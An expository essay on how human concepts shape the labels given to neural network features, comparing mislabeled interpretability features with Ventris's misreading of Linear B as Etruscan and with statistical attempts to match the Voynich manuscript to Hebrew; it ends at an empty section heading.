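# Imposing human concepts when labeling neural network features

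## What a feature label is and where it comes from

A neural network is a program whose behavior comes mostly from numbers adjusted during training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The people who build one know how it learns, but they don't know in detail what it has learned. Researchers in the field of interpretability try to find out by looking for recurring patterns in the network's internal arithmetic. They describe these patterns with words or phrases called labels, such as "mentions of coffee" or "expressions of regret".

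The words in a feature label come from a dataset that people annotated, a person who looks at examples, or a language model trained on human writing. Each source relies on human concepts that were formed before anyone examined the network, and the network's own concepts may not be among them. A pattern that nobody has a word for may get no label, or it may get the nearest available word. Scholars deciphering ancient scripts had a similar difficulty when they assumed they knew which language they were reading.

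### Activations, neurons and features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a series of layers. In each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A neuron is one position in the list. Researchers say that a neuron responds to, or fires on, certain inputs if its activation is large on those inputs and near zero on the rest.

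One can also read several neurons together, by fixing a weight for each and adding up the results. A set of weights like this is a direction in activation space. Here is a made-up layer with two neurons, and one direction that takes the first neuron and subtracts half of the second:

| Word | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 1 minus half of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffeeshop | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| coffin | 8 | 0 | 8 |
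| espresso | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| barista | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| casket | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 is hard to name because it fires on both coffins and espresso. The last column has a clearer pattern, with 8 for the two words that begin with "coff" and 0 for everything else. These numbers are invented, but *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) reports a very similar pattern in Llama 3.1, an open language model.

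A feature is a neuron or a direction that researchers treat as one unit of what the network represents. They have not settled on a more precise definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining features as properties of the input that humans can understand. They decided against this, giving the example of AlphaFold, a protein-folding system that might well rely on a chemical structure no chemist has yet understood. They preferred to count as a feature any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), allows that a network may have concepts with no natural human description, but reserves the word "feature" for representations of concepts that humans can interpret.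 This narrower definition rules out features that humans cannot name, while the one in *Toy Models of Superposition* leaves open whether such features exist.

Neurons that respond to several apparently unrelated things, like neuron 1 above, are common and are called polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features have to share neurons. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a very small network with five features and only two dimensions to store them in. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five, with their directions arranged like the points of a pentagon. These directions overlap, so one active feature looks like faint activity in others, but features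 that are usually absent are seldom active at the same time. A single neuron then responds to features along several directions, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likens this to the way a flat projection mixes up the variables of a higher-dimensional object.

For large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis, as Barez and colleagues stress. Neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough of them for each feature to have its own. In the table, for example, two neurons have only a spelling and a topic to store. Calling inputs "unrelated" is also a human judgment. Coffeeshops and coffins seem unrelated in meaning, but the words have similar spellings. A neuron that fires on two sorts of input may be mixing two features, or it may respond to one property that no one has thought of, and a list of the inputs will not always be enough to tell which.

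### Probes, sparse autoencoders and steering

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a human-chosen property from a network's activations. The researcher collects inputs, marks whether each one has the property, records the activations and fits the classifier, which is often a simple weighted sum with a cutoff. A probe for "has to do with coffee", trained on the five words above, could learn the rule "neuron 2 is above 2" and get every word right. High accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it, and a powerful enough probe can succeed by memorizing. A standard check is to train a second probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first. If the difference is small, the first probe's accuracy is weak evidence about the network.

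A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers don't have to choose a property in advance. In the toy layer, an SAE might learn the two patterns (1, 0) and (0.5, 1), and rewrite "coffeeshop" as 8 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0.5, 1), which gives back the original (10, 4). "Coffin" needs only the first pattern and "espresso" only the second. In the standard version, training minimizes the error of this reconstruction plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients, which pushes most of them to zero. Real dictionaries are far larger than the layers they describe. Ronge and colleagues used dictionaries with 32,768 features for each layer of Llama 3.1, eight times the width of the layer. Researchers choose the dictionary's size, and their choice affects which features they find. Researchers at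 the AI company Anthropic found one San Francisco feature with a dictionary of a million entries, two with four million and eleven with 34 million. An SAE produces only numbered directions, which are named afterwards.

Steering means raising or lowering a feature to see how the output changes. The researcher adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the network is running, and compares the text with what the network would otherwise have written. When Ronge and colleagues raised a feature labeled "mentions of coffee and related terms", Llama completed "My favorite drink is" with coffee instead of a margarita. But when they raised a tennis feature slightly, the favorite sport the model named changed from baseball to soccer, and it became tennis only at twice the strength. Steering is therefore good evidence that a direction has some influence on the output, but weaker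 evidence about what the direction stands for, because steering along one direction can change several features at once.

### Where the words come from

The oldest systematic source of feature labels is the probing dataset, a set of inputs annotated with human concepts that researchers use to test which of those concepts a network represents. Before the test begins, someone has to list the concepts and decide what each one covers, such as whether a teahouse that sells espresso is "coffee-related". Researchers then measure how well the network's activations line up with each concept, and the best match becomes the label, so a concept that is not on the list can never be chosen. A poor score does not show that the network lacks a concept, because the probe may have been too weak to extract it.

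A human reader starts with the inputs on which a feature fires most strongly and tries to say what they have in common. Barez and colleagues trace this practice to work from 2015 and 2016, in which researchers examined individual neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or line length. Nobody had trained those networks specifically to track brackets, so this was a real discovery. The reader isn't limited to a fixed list of labels, and she can give up if she finds no pattern. But she assumes that the inputs she sees are typical of the feature, and that she would recognize anything they have in common. The method is also too slow for anyone to read through 32,768 features in each of 32 layers.

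That is why most labels now come from an explainer model, a language model that labels another model's features or activations. Researchers run a large collection of texts through the network, select the passages that activate a feature most, and prompt the explainer for a short description of what activates it. In the best-known early case, from 2023, GPT-4 labeled the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2. This method keeps the human reader's assumptions and adds others. In their course notes *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) point out that any method based on activations needs a chosen set of texts, and that different sets can lead to different descriptions of the same feature. The method also assumes that a short phrase in ordinary language is the right kind of description. And because the explainer learned from human writing, its vocabulary is wide but still human.

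### Three claims in one label

The label "references to coffee" could mean that mentions of coffee activate the feature, that the feature pushes the network towards writing about coffee when active, or that the feature represents coffee. Most readers will take it to mean the last. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested labels separately against a feature's input and its output. For the input test, a language model wrote some sentences that should activate the feature according to the label and some that should not, and the researchers compared the activations. For the output test, they steered the feature, steered two random features for comparison, and asked another model which batch of text fitted the label. Labels that an explainer model wrote from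 activating passages usually did best on the input test. On the output test, they generally did worse than labels it wrote from the words the feature makes more likely. The gaps in both directions were as high as 15 to 30 percent.

One of their examples shows how the first claim can be true and the third false. The feature fires mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business, so "business competition" accurately describes what activates it. When they amplified it, the model produced words about war. They interpret the feature as promoting the idea of war in social and commercial settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war". Someone who looked only at the inputs would have mislabeled the feature, even while describing those inputs correctly.

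To test the third claim, Ronge and colleagues adopt two criteria from Freiesleben. The part of the network must activate when the concept appears in the input, and tampering with it must change the role the concept plays in the output. They applied this test to a feature in layer 29 of Llama that an explainer model had named "references to coffee". The feature fired equally on "coffeeshop" and "coffin", but it did not track the coffee terms in a paragraph about baristas, espresso and cappuccinos. When they suppressed it and gave the model a sentence about five people at a funeral lowering something, the model wrote "casket" where it would have written "coffin". The feature evidently represents a string of letters rather than the concept of coffee.

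What bothers me about this case, as it should bother anyone who relies on labels, is how easily the wrong label could have survived.

Without the "coffin" row, the label "the word coffee" would fit the last column of the table perfectly. Steering might not have exposed the mistake either, since raising the same feature far enough on the prompt "My favorite drink is" made Llama answer "coffee". Someone who believed the label would have had no reason to try the inputs on which it fails.

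### Missed and misnamed

An alien representation is a pattern that the network uses but that matches no concept humans have a word for. A labeling method can miss such a pattern, or misname it by reporting it under a human label that does not fit.

The coffee probe on the toy layer scored five out of five, but a researcher who stopped there would not have known that the same two neurons also encoded a spelling. Automated labeling can also miss things. If no passage in the collection activates a feature, researchers call the feature "dead", and they have no examples to show the explainer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues started from the words that these features promote and found inputs that activate some of them.

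Misnaming is harder to notice, because a misnamed feature looks like a success. Ronge and colleagues found a feature labeled "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts" that was active on more than 96% of all tokens, so the label describes it poorly. The feature may still match some other human concept. The coffee feature was misnamed too, and "words containing coff" is a good human description that the explainer didn't produce. A wrong label is evidence that the labeling went wrong, but showing that no human label would fit takes further work.

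### Scripts, sound values and languages

Decipherment also has a gap between signs and what they stand for, and it involves three separate unknowns: the script, or set of written signs; the sound values, or how the signs are pronounced, regardless of what the words mean; and the language those sounds make up. Knowing one of these does not give you the others. The Etruscans of ancient Italy wrote in an alphabet adapted from Greek, so scholars can read an Etruscan inscription aloud with fair confidence, but they understand only part of it because the language has no well-understood relative. When all that survives is an unknown script, scholars may be tempted to guess the language first, as Michael Ventris did when he expected the tablets in Linear B, a script of Bronze Age Greece and Crete, to be in something like Etruscan. A guess about the language suggests sound values for the signs, which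 then produce words that seem to confirm the guess.

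## Linear B read as Etruscan

Ventris first published his guess that the language on the tablets was related to Etruscan in 1940, when he was eighteen, in the *American Journal of Archaeology*. He was still expecting something like Etruscan in the spring of 1952. For a few weeks that spring, he could pronounce some of the words correctly but was looking for them in the wrong language, until he found in June that the tablets were in Greek.

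*The Decipherment of Linear B* (Chadwick, 1958) is the classic account of how this happened. John Chadwick, a Cambridge classicist, was hardly neutral, since he began working with Ventris in July 1952. But he could draw on twenty Work Notes that Ventris had copied and mailed to other scholars as he worked, which record his mistakes as well as his correct steps.

### Why nobody expected Greek

Arthur Evans, an English archaeologist, began digging at Knossos on Crete in 1900 and found the first tablets within a week or so. Because civilization was much older on Crete than on the Greek mainland, he concluded that a non-Greek people, whom he called Minoans after the legendary King Minos, had once ruled over the Greeks. This suggested that the palace records at Knossos were in the Minoans' language. Few archaeologists dared to question Evans's view, and A. J. B. Wace, who did, could not dig in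 Greece for a long time.

There also seemed to be linguistic evidence against Greek, based on a script that Greeks on Cyprus later used. Each sign in that script stands for a syllable, and scholars had been able to read it since the 1870s. A few of its signs look like signs in Linear B. Many Greek words end in *s*, which the Cypriots wrote with the sign *se*. Linear B has a very similar sign, but it rarely comes at the end of a word, because the scribes left out a final *s*. Scholars assumed that both scripts followed the same spelling rules, so they took the sign's rarity at the end of words as evidence that the language was not Greek.

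Evans found a clue that the language might be Greek. One Knossos tablet had drawings of horses' heads, with a two-sign word beside two smaller heads without manes. With the Cypriot sound values, the word read *po-lo*, and the Greek for "foal" is *polos*. Evans rejected the reading because he was sure the language could not be Greek.

In 1939 the American archaeologist Carl Blegen found about 600 more tablets at Pylos, on the mainland, where Homer had placed the palace of the Greek king Nestor. This should have made it more plausible that the tablets were written in Greek. Archaeologists suggested instead that raiders had carried the tablets off from Crete, or had captured the scribes, or that the people of the mainland palaces were not Greeks either.

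Etruscan was a reasonable candidate if Greek was ruled out, since an ancient tradition held that the Etruscans had come to Italy from the Aegean. Ventris admitted in 1940 that his attempt to fit the language to the tablets had failed, but he kept the idea, and wrote that the Greek theory rested on "a deliberate disregard for historical plausibility". Ventris (1948), in *Letter from Michael Ventris to Alice Kober*, still took Linear B to be the script of an Etruscan language. In the winter of 1949–50 he sent a questionnaire to twelve scholars working on the Cretan scripts, and ten replied. Most expected an Indo-European language, perhaps close to Hittite, a language of ancient Anatolia. Ventris was in the minority that preferred something like Etruscan. Greek is also Indo-European, but according to Chadwick nobody seriously considered it.

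### Decipherments that began with a language

Other scholars had been less cautious and had tried to fit Linear B to Hebrew, Sumerian, Finnish and Basque, according to *The decipherment of Linear B* (Lyons, 2024). They usually chose a language, decided what object a sign looked like, and gave the sign that object's name in the chosen language. In 1931 F. G. Gordon did this with Basque and translated some inventories from Knossos as elegiac poems. He read one tablet upside down and mistook a chariot frame for a vase pouring out liquid.

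Bedřich Hrozný was a much more serious scholar. He had made his name by showing that Hittite was Indo-European, and in 1949 he read Linear B as a language related to Hittite. He chose sound values for its signs based on their resemblance to signs in half a dozen other scripts, from Egyptian to Phoenician. He translated one Pylos text as a record of tribute and saffron. Chadwick's translation of the same text describes a priestess, some key-bearers and others holding leases of wheat land.

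Scholars who guessed that the language was Greek did no better if they used the same method. The Bulgarian scholar Vladimir Georgiev thought that the tablets were in archaic Greek mixed with many words from an older language. He could therefore count whatever looked Greek as a success and assign the rest to the older language. He translated a phrase on a Knossos tablet as "to the great grandmother-eagle". The accepted reading is "in the month of Karaerios", and none of the signs has the value Georgiev gave it. Axel Persson, a Swedish archaeologist, read some marks on the rim of a jar as the name of the god Poseidon. Ventris later examined the jar and decided that the marks were not writing.

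### Bennett's list and Kober's endings

Before counting signs or comparing words, scholars had to decide which marks were the same sign. This is hard in an unknown script, because a reader who has never seen our alphabet cannot tell that G and C are different letters while an I with serifs and an I without them are the same. The University of Cambridge credits the definitive list of signs and their variants to Emmett L. Bennett Jr., a student of Blegen's who published the Pylos tablets in 1951.

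The list had about 89 signs, apart from the pictures and numerals. An alphabet needs far fewer, and a script with one sign per word needs thousands, so the signs probably stood for syllables. If each sign stands for a vowel or for a consonant plus a vowel, a word that begins with a vowel must begin with a vowel sign, while most vowels inside a word are part of a consonant-plus-vowel sign. Signs that are especially common at the beginning of words are therefore likely to be plain vowels. Evans had noticed two signs that were especially common there. He thought one looked like a double axe, a religious symbol on Crete, and the other like a throne and sceptre, so he guessed that they marked words as "religious" and "royal". The double axe turned out to be *a*, and the throne *o*.

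Alice Kober (1906–1950), a professor at Brooklyn College, asked whether the words changed their endings for grammatical reasons, as Latin words do. Some tablets list people or animals and add them up at the bottom, with a word that must mean "total". Kober showed that this word had one form for men and one class of animals, and another for women and a different class of animals. She had therefore identified grammatical gender without knowing how the words were pronounced. She also found sets of related words with a short form and two longer variants, which suggested further inflection.

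### The grid

Ventris turned these changes of ending into a table, which he called the grid. Nash explains the principle in *Cracking the Code of Linear B* with *alumnus*, *alumni* and *alumna*. In a syllabic script these words would differ only in their last sign, which would stand for *nus*, *ni* or *na*. Even if the three signs looked nothing alike, a reader who saw them alternate at the end of the same word could suspect that they shared a consonant.

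Here is a small part of the reasoning, with the signs identified by their standard numbers. The word for "total" is 05-12 in the masculine and 05-31 in the feminine. The words for "boy" and "girl" are 70-42 and 70-54. Signs 12 and 31 therefore probably share a consonant, and so do 42 and 54. If masculine words all form their feminines in the same way, like *bonus* and *bona* or *dominus* and *domina* in Latin, then 12 and 42 should share a vowel, and 31 and 54 should share a different one.

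| | Vowel of the masculine ending | Vowel of the feminine ending |
|---|---|---|
| Consonant of "total" | 12 | 31 |
| Consonant of "boy" and "girl" | 42 | 54 |

None of the four signs has a known sound yet. But anyone who learns the sound of sign 12 also learns the consonant of 31 and the vowel of 42.

Scribal corrections revealed more links between signs. One scribe began a name with sign 38 and then corrected it to sign 28, which suggests that the two sounded similar. By September 1951 Ventris had a grid with five vowel columns and fifteen consonant rows. By February 1952, by Nash's count, he had placed 48 signs and got only seven wrong.

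The grid did depend on assumptions about the language, and its links would have been worthless if the endings had not been inflections of this kind. But Ventris did not have to identify the language, and he could work out the function of some words without knowing how to pronounce them. Sign 78, for instance, often came at the end of successive items in a list, so he concluded it meant "and", like the Latin *-que*.

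Meanwhile he kept comparing the endings with Etruscan ones. In the autumn of 1951 he remarked that the Greek ending *-eus* almost perfectly matched the way sign 10 behaved at the end of words. He was right but didn't pursue the idea. In March 1952 he devoted much of a Work Note to Etruscan parallels for another ending, which in many of the words was the Greek dative plural *-si*.

### The letter of 26 April 1952

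By April Ventris was trying out sounds for the signs. In a letter to Bennett, which Nash prints, he was intrigued by a word he could now read as *a-mi-ni-so*, because Amnisos was a harbour town near Knossos. He read another word as *ko-no-so* and wrote "KNOSSOS" beside it with question marks. Then he asked who the *ki-ri-te-wi-ja-i* were, a group of people whose name followed *ko-no-so* and also appeared at Pylos. (The printed letter has *re* for *te*.) He suggested the Etruscan *ciliθeviia*, from *cilθ*, "land" or "country", with the meaning "peasants, locals", again with question marks.

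The sound values were mostly those scholars still use. Linear B does not distinguish *l* from *r*, so *ki-ri* could stand for *cili*. The proposed meaning suited a list of people. Nash knows that the tablets are in Greek but still calls the Etruscan version nearly plausible.

Ventris's mistake closely resembles the labeling of the coffee feature in Llama, where the measurements were exact but the label was wrong. He had worked out the signs well but matched them to the wrong language. A more accurate grid would not have exposed this mistake. He needed to try Etruscan on many more words, including some whose meaning he already knew from the context.

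### From place names to Greek

On 1 June 1952 Ventris wrote his twentieth Work Note, on whether the tablets might be in Greek. He called it "a frivolous digression". He started from place names, since these often survive when the language of a region changes. He thought Kober's sets of related words might be the names of Cretan towns and adjectives formed from them.

He first needed a few sounds. Sign 08, the double axe, was probably *a*, because it began so many words. Two other signs resembled the Cypriot *na* and *ti*. If those values were right, he knew the grid's row for *n* and its column for *i*, and the sign where they crossed, number 30, had to be *ni*. The script had no way to write *mn* without a vowel in between, so Amnisos should look something like *a-mi-ni-so*, with 08 first and 30 third. He found only one suitable word, 08-73-30-12. The grid already had 73 and 30 in the same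 vowel column, as *mi* and *ni* required, which made 12 *so*. Another common name was 70-52-12. Using the grid, he could now read all of it except the first consonant, *?o-no-so*, and Knossos was the obvious candidate.

However, place names could not show which language the tablets were written in, because many towns in Greece, including Athens and Corinth, have names that are not Greek in origin. Ventris also found a word that looked like "coriander", but Chadwick points out that Greek had probably borrowed it from another language.

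The grammar was much better evidence. The adjectives formed from Amnisos now read *a-mi-ni-si-jo* and *a-mi-ni-si-ja*, which in Greek would be *Amnisios* and *Amnisia*. A puzzling ending came out as *-jo-jo*, which resembles the old Greek genitive *-oio*. The four signs in the table above also began to make sense. "Total" became *to-so* and *to-sa*, and Greek has *tossos*, "so much". "Boy" and "girl" both began with *ko-*. Scholars could reconstruct their early forms, *korwos* and *korwa*, from the Greek dialects, and *ko-wo* and *ko-wa* would fit these if the scribes left out the *r* and the final *s*. Ventris had put sign 42 in the wrong vowel column of his full grid, and this reading corrected it.

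Sign 78 stood for a very common word meaning "and", which was attached to the end of another word. The Greek word used this way is *te*, but the decipherment gave 78 a different consonant, which scholars now write as *q*, so the word was read as *qe*. Ventris listed this among the features that did not look Greek. He didn't know that early Greek had a *kw* sound which later became *p*, *t* or *k*, depending on the sounds around it. Latin kept the sound, so it has *quattuor* for "four" where the Greek of Athens has *tettares*, and *-que* for "and" where Greek has *te*. The Linear B texts are several centuries older than Homer, so *qe* is the form they should have.

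This explanation deserves some suspicion, because anyone defending a bad decipherment can say that the language was different then. It is convincing here because philologists had inferred the *kw* sound long before anyone could read the tablets. Nash is not sure when Ventris understood this, but by 18 June Ventris had given the sign the value *pe*, which at least had a consonant that *kw* could later have become.

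Ventris announced his conclusion on BBC radio on 1 July. Chadwick heard the talk, obtained a copy of the grid and tried the values. Within four days he had found 23 plausible Greek words, some of which Ventris had not yet noticed. In his first letter to Ventris, now in the University of Cambridge's online selection *The Ventris-Chadwick Correspondence*, he proposed the value *pu* for a sign that Ventris had not been able to read. That value produced the name Pylos and *a-pu*, a form of the Greek word for "from" that Chadwick knew from certain dialects.

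### The tripod tablet

A sceptic could still object that Ventris and Chadwick had chosen their sound values to produce Greek words. To answer this, they needed a text they had not used in their work. In *Letter from Michael Ventris to Emmett L. Bennett, Jr., July 9, 1952*, Ventris (1952) mentioned that he had sent Blegen his word list and table of sound values and looked forward to seeing them applied to the Pylos tablets.

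Blegen's team found about 400 new tablets that summer. A hard crust of lime covered many of the signs, and museum staff spent the winter removing it. When Blegen could read the tablets in the spring of 1953, he tried Ventris's values on a list of pots. The scribe had drawn each kind of pot next to the words for it.

| Drawing | Number | Words with Ventris's values | Meaning in Greek |
|---|---|---|---|
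| Cauldron on three legs | 2 | *ti-ri-po-de* | two tripods |
| Cauldron on three legs | 1 | *ti-ri-po* | tripod |
| Vessel with four handles | 1 | *qe-to-ro-we* | four-eared |
| Vessel with three handles | 1 | *ti-ri-jo-we* | three-eared |
| Vessel with no handles | 1 | *a-no-we* | without ears |

("Ears" is the usual Greek word for the handles of a pot.)

The drawings show what the words should mean without assuming any particular language. Read as Greek, the words match the number of legs and handles, and *ti-ri-po-de* has the ending that early Greek used for two of a thing. The sign *qe*, which had looked like evidence against Greek, also appears at the start of "four", where an early form of Greek should have *kw*.

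The fit was not perfect. Scholars disagreed about some of the words describing the tripods, and one entry uses the ending for two pots beside the number 1, which Chadwick put down to a slip by the scribe. Still, a wrong set of sound values probably could not have produced this list. Chadwick called the odds against a chance agreement astronomical, though he did not try to calculate them. The tablet convinced Bennett, who had been wavering for months.

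It did not convince Arthur Beattie, the professor of Greek at Edinburgh. He argued that readers could not know which words Ventris had used to fix the values, so the words cited as proof might be the same ones he had started from. The spelling rules made this worry reasonable. The sign *ka* can stand for *ka*, *ga* or *kha*, and scribes left out many consonants, so *ka-ko* is read as *khalkos*, "bronze". Paul Chantraine, a French authority on Greek who accepted the decipherment, also complained that the rules made it too easy to find Greek words.

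Chadwick replied that every value has to work in many words at once. In an English cipher where XYZ and ZYX are both nouns and XYYZ is an adjective, "god", "dog" and "good" support one another, and a wrong guess for any of them would turn the others into nonsense. Another critic, Young, told a story in which the names of a whole group of scholars, written in Linear B syllables, could pass for the names of Greek gods. Palaima (2020) tried this with the names of Young and five other sceptics, and none of them could pass for a god's name. This refutes the story, though six names are too few to show how often the rules would produce Greek by accident. The tripod tablet is a better answer to Beattie, since Ventris could not have used it to work out any of the values.

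A further check came in 1955, when Chadwick was sorting damaged fragments in the museum at Iraklion and found the missing left-hand end of the tablet on which Evans had read and rejected "foal". This piece had the opening words of the two lines, *i-qo* and *o-no*, which are Greek for "horses" and "asses".

### What Greek had that Etruscan lacked

Ventris's mistake was more than assuming a known language, since Greek was one too. He reached Greek partly by borrowing sound values from Cypriot and guessing at place names. He was right about *na*, but some of his confidence came from a bad reason, that *n* was common in Etruscan endings. Nash says this did not matter much, because Ventris could check the guess against the grid.

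The Greek proposal was easier to disprove than the Etruscan one. Scholars knew Greek in detail, down to the older forms behind its dialects, so a Greek reading had to have the right endings and consonants for its date. They knew far less Etruscan. When Ventris found a rough Etruscan match for a word, he had little to check it against, and it did not help him read the next word. The Greek matches did help him read other words. For example, once he had *so* from Amnisos, he had part of the word for "total", and every further value had to agree with the earlier ones.

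Ventris had also kept the grid separate from his theory about the language, so when he gave up Etruscan he could keep almost everything else. Gordon could not have given up Basque in the same way, because all his sign values came from it.

The choice was harder than it looks in hindsight. In April 1952 the case for Greek included the foal and the ending *-eus*, and either alone was hardly better evidence than *ciliθeviia*. Chadwick had tried Greek on the few published Pylos texts in about 1946 but had too little material to tell whether it fit. By the autumn of 1951, though, Ventris had a good grid and had noticed *-eus*, and he could have tried Greek with very little effort. He put it off because he and nearly everyone else in the field had ruled Greek out on historical grounds.

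Ventris was also lucky that the tablets were in a known language. If their language had had no known relative, as may be the case with Linear A, the older Cretan script, his grid could have been just as accurate, and he could have got the same sounds from the names Amnisos and Knossos. He would still have known which words meant "total", "boy" and "girl". But the Etruscan reading of *ki-ri-te-wi-ja-i* might have remained the best suggestion anyone had, because there would have been no Greek reading to replace it.

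## Undeciphered texts matched to the nearest known language

Ventris tried languages one at a time, and few seemed worth trying. A computer can compare an unread text with hundreds of languages and rank them by fit. But some language always ranks first, even if the right one was not included or the text is not in any language.

The best-known undeciphered text to be matched to a known language is the Voynich manuscript, a 240-page book in a script that nobody can read, on parchment radiocarbon-dated to between 1404 and 1438. In *Decoding Anagrammed Texts Written in an Unknown Language and Script* (2016), Hauer and Kondrak compared it with 380 languages and concluded that Hebrew was the most likely.

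### Three ways to rank 380 languages

Hauer and Kondrak assumed that each Voynich symbol always stands for the same letter. Replacing letters this way preserves some of a text's statistics, and they used three of them.

The simplest way to identify the language of an enciphered text is by letter frequency. If the most common letter in the original text makes up 12% of it, the most common symbol in the enciphered version will too. The second method uses a word's decomposition pattern, which lists how often each of its letters occurs, from most to least. "Seems" has two *s*'s, two *e*'s and one *m*, so its pattern is (2, 2, 1), while "beams" has (1, 1, 1, 1, 1). Scrambling the letters of a word does not change its pattern. The third method, trial decipherment, solves the cipher once for each candidate language. A program keeps swapping letters until the pairs of neighboring letters are as typical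 of that language as possible, then picks the language that yields the most probable text.

For the first two methods they needed a distance between two texts, and they used this one:

d = −ln Σ √(pᵢ qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of the *i*-th letter or pattern in the two texts. If the shares are identical, the sum is 1 and the distance is 0. If there are only two patterns, split 50–50 in one text and 70–30 in the other, the distance is about 0.021. If the second text is split 80–20 instead, the distance rises to 0.053.

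The methods were tested on translations of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. One part of each translation served as the sample of the language, and another part was enciphered. A random guess at the language would be right 0.3% of the time.

| Method | Correct on the test texts | Result for the Voynich manuscript |
|---|---|---|
| Letter frequency | 67.9% | Mazatec first |
| Decomposition patterns | 85.5% | Hebrew first, then Malay in Arabic script |
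| Trial decipherment | 97.1% | Hebrew and Esperanto consistently near the top |

Hauer and Kondrak excluded Mazatec and Esperanto on historical grounds. Mazatec is a language of southern Mexico, and the manuscript is older than Columbus's voyages. Esperanto is a modern invention. These exclusions were far safer than Evans's exclusion of Greek, but it is still a bad sign that the most accurate method ranked an impossible language so high. Hauer and Kondrak suggest that Esperanto's very regular endings happen to suit the manuscript's repetitive words. If so, a language can rank high because of one trait it shares with the text.

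The evidence for Hebrew was strongest in the decomposition patterns. Its distance from the manuscript was 0.020, and the runner-up, Malay, was at 0.048.

### What the 97 percent covers

The press hailed the paper as a solution in January 2018, according to voynich.nu's *Hauer and Kondrak (2016)*. Kondrak denied having deciphered the manuscript. In Moment's *Is This Mysterious Language Hebrew?* (2018), he said he would be "97 percent certain" of the program's choice, assuming the right language was among the 380, but he agreed that the program could not identify a language outside that set.

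The result depends mostly on the assumption that the right language is on the list. That was true in every test, so the tests don't show what the program does when the right language is missing. The sample and the disguised text also came from the same translation of the same document. This made the tests easier than the real task, because nobody has a sample that close to a fifteenth-century book on an unknown subject.

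Hauer and Kondrak's own theory of the cipher also casts doubt on whether the 97% applies to the manuscript. They suspected that the writer had rearranged the letters of each word into a fixed order. To check this, they looked for the alphabetical order that the words came closest to following. In the manuscript, slightly less than one pair of letters per word was out of order, compared with about two and a half in English. Trial decipherment, the method with 97% accuracy, depends on which letters are next to each other, and rearranging them would destroy that information. If their theory is right, the relevant figure is the 85.5% for decomposition patterns.

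That method did better in a smaller test on 50 scrambled texts in five European languages, identifying the correct language for 49. It mistook a German article on technology for Greek. Hauer and Kondrak point out that anyone could have caught the mistake at the next step, because most of the "Greek" words it produced were not in the Greek vocabulary.

Hauer and Kondrak tried this next step on ten pages of the manuscript. A larger share of the words were real when the program deciphered them into Hebrew than into English, Italian, Latin or Arabic. However, when they removed the vowels from English, Italian and Latin, those languages did about as well as Hebrew, which is normally written without most of its vowels. Leaving out vowels makes matches easier to find, since someone who may reorder the consonants *n*, *r* and *t* and add any vowels can read them as "rent", "torn", "train", "tenor"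 or "intro". A high share of real words is therefore weak evidence for Hebrew. Hauer and Kondrak preferred Hebrew to the other three because its decomposition patterns were much closer to the manuscript's.

None of the decipherments made grammatical sense. A native Hebrew speaker found the first line not quite coherent. After a few spelling corrections, Google Translate turned it into "She made recommendations to the priest, man of the house and me and people." Such a translation is little evidence that a decipherment is correct. Borschel-Dan reported in *Scientists claim to crack an elusive centuries-old code* that when Lisa Fagin Davis, a scholar of medieval manuscripts, gave Google Translate an ordinary transcription of some Voynich text, the program identified the language as Hindi and produced a somewhat intelligible translation.

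### Is Hebrew more than the best of a bad lot?

Shlomo Argamon, a computer scientist, told Borschel-Dan that "one of the languages had to be on top", and that a language outside the comparison might score much higher. Earlier researchers had found other matches using other statistics. Hauer and Kondrak mention a study of letter frequencies whose five best candidates included Moldavian and Thai, and another in which word lengths matched Quranic Arabic while letter predictability resembled romanized Chinese.

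A user called ReneZ defended the result in a 2018 forum thread named after the paper, *Decoding Anagrammed Texts Written in an Unknown Language and Script*. He argued that Argamon's remark understated how far Hebrew stood apart from the other languages, and that nobody understood why it did. This is a fair reply, because the fact that some language had to be the closest match does not explain why Hebrew was less than half as far away as the runner-up.

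But Hebrew could have a clear lead even if the manuscript is not in Hebrew. Researchers could test how often one language wins clearly when the list doesn't include the right answer. They could remove a language from the list and rank the rest against a text written in it, or rank all 380 against meaningless text made to look like language. If clear winners were common in these tests, Hebrew's lead would be weak evidence that the manuscript is in Hebrew.

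Two features of the manuscript also cast doubt on Hebrew. Moment reports that scholars generally agree the text runs from left to right, while Hebrew runs from right to left. The manuscript also appears to have one-letter words, which Hebrew lacks.

The assumption that one symbol stands for one letter may be wrong too. Michael Greshko's Naibbe cipher breaks a text into chunks of one or two letters and writes each letter as a group of Voynich symbols. The writer draws cards to decide which of six substitution tables to use (The Art Newspaper, 2026). Schneier (2025), in *Substitution Cipher Based on The Voynich Manuscript*, quotes Greshko's finding that Latin and Italian texts enciphered this way reproduce many of the manuscript's statistics and can still be deciphered. A Latin text could therefore look like the manuscript, though this doesn't show that the manuscript is in Latin. If the manuscript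 were enciphered this way, a program that counted each symbol as a letter would compare the wrong units with every language on its list.

A text can resemble Hebrew without containing a message. *A Generative Grammar Underlying the Voynich Manuscript, the Pastiche Hypothesis* (2026) also finds the manuscript's text closer to Hebrew or Arabic than to Indo-European languages, but concludes that it is a structured imitation of language.

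### Iberian and the possibility of no match

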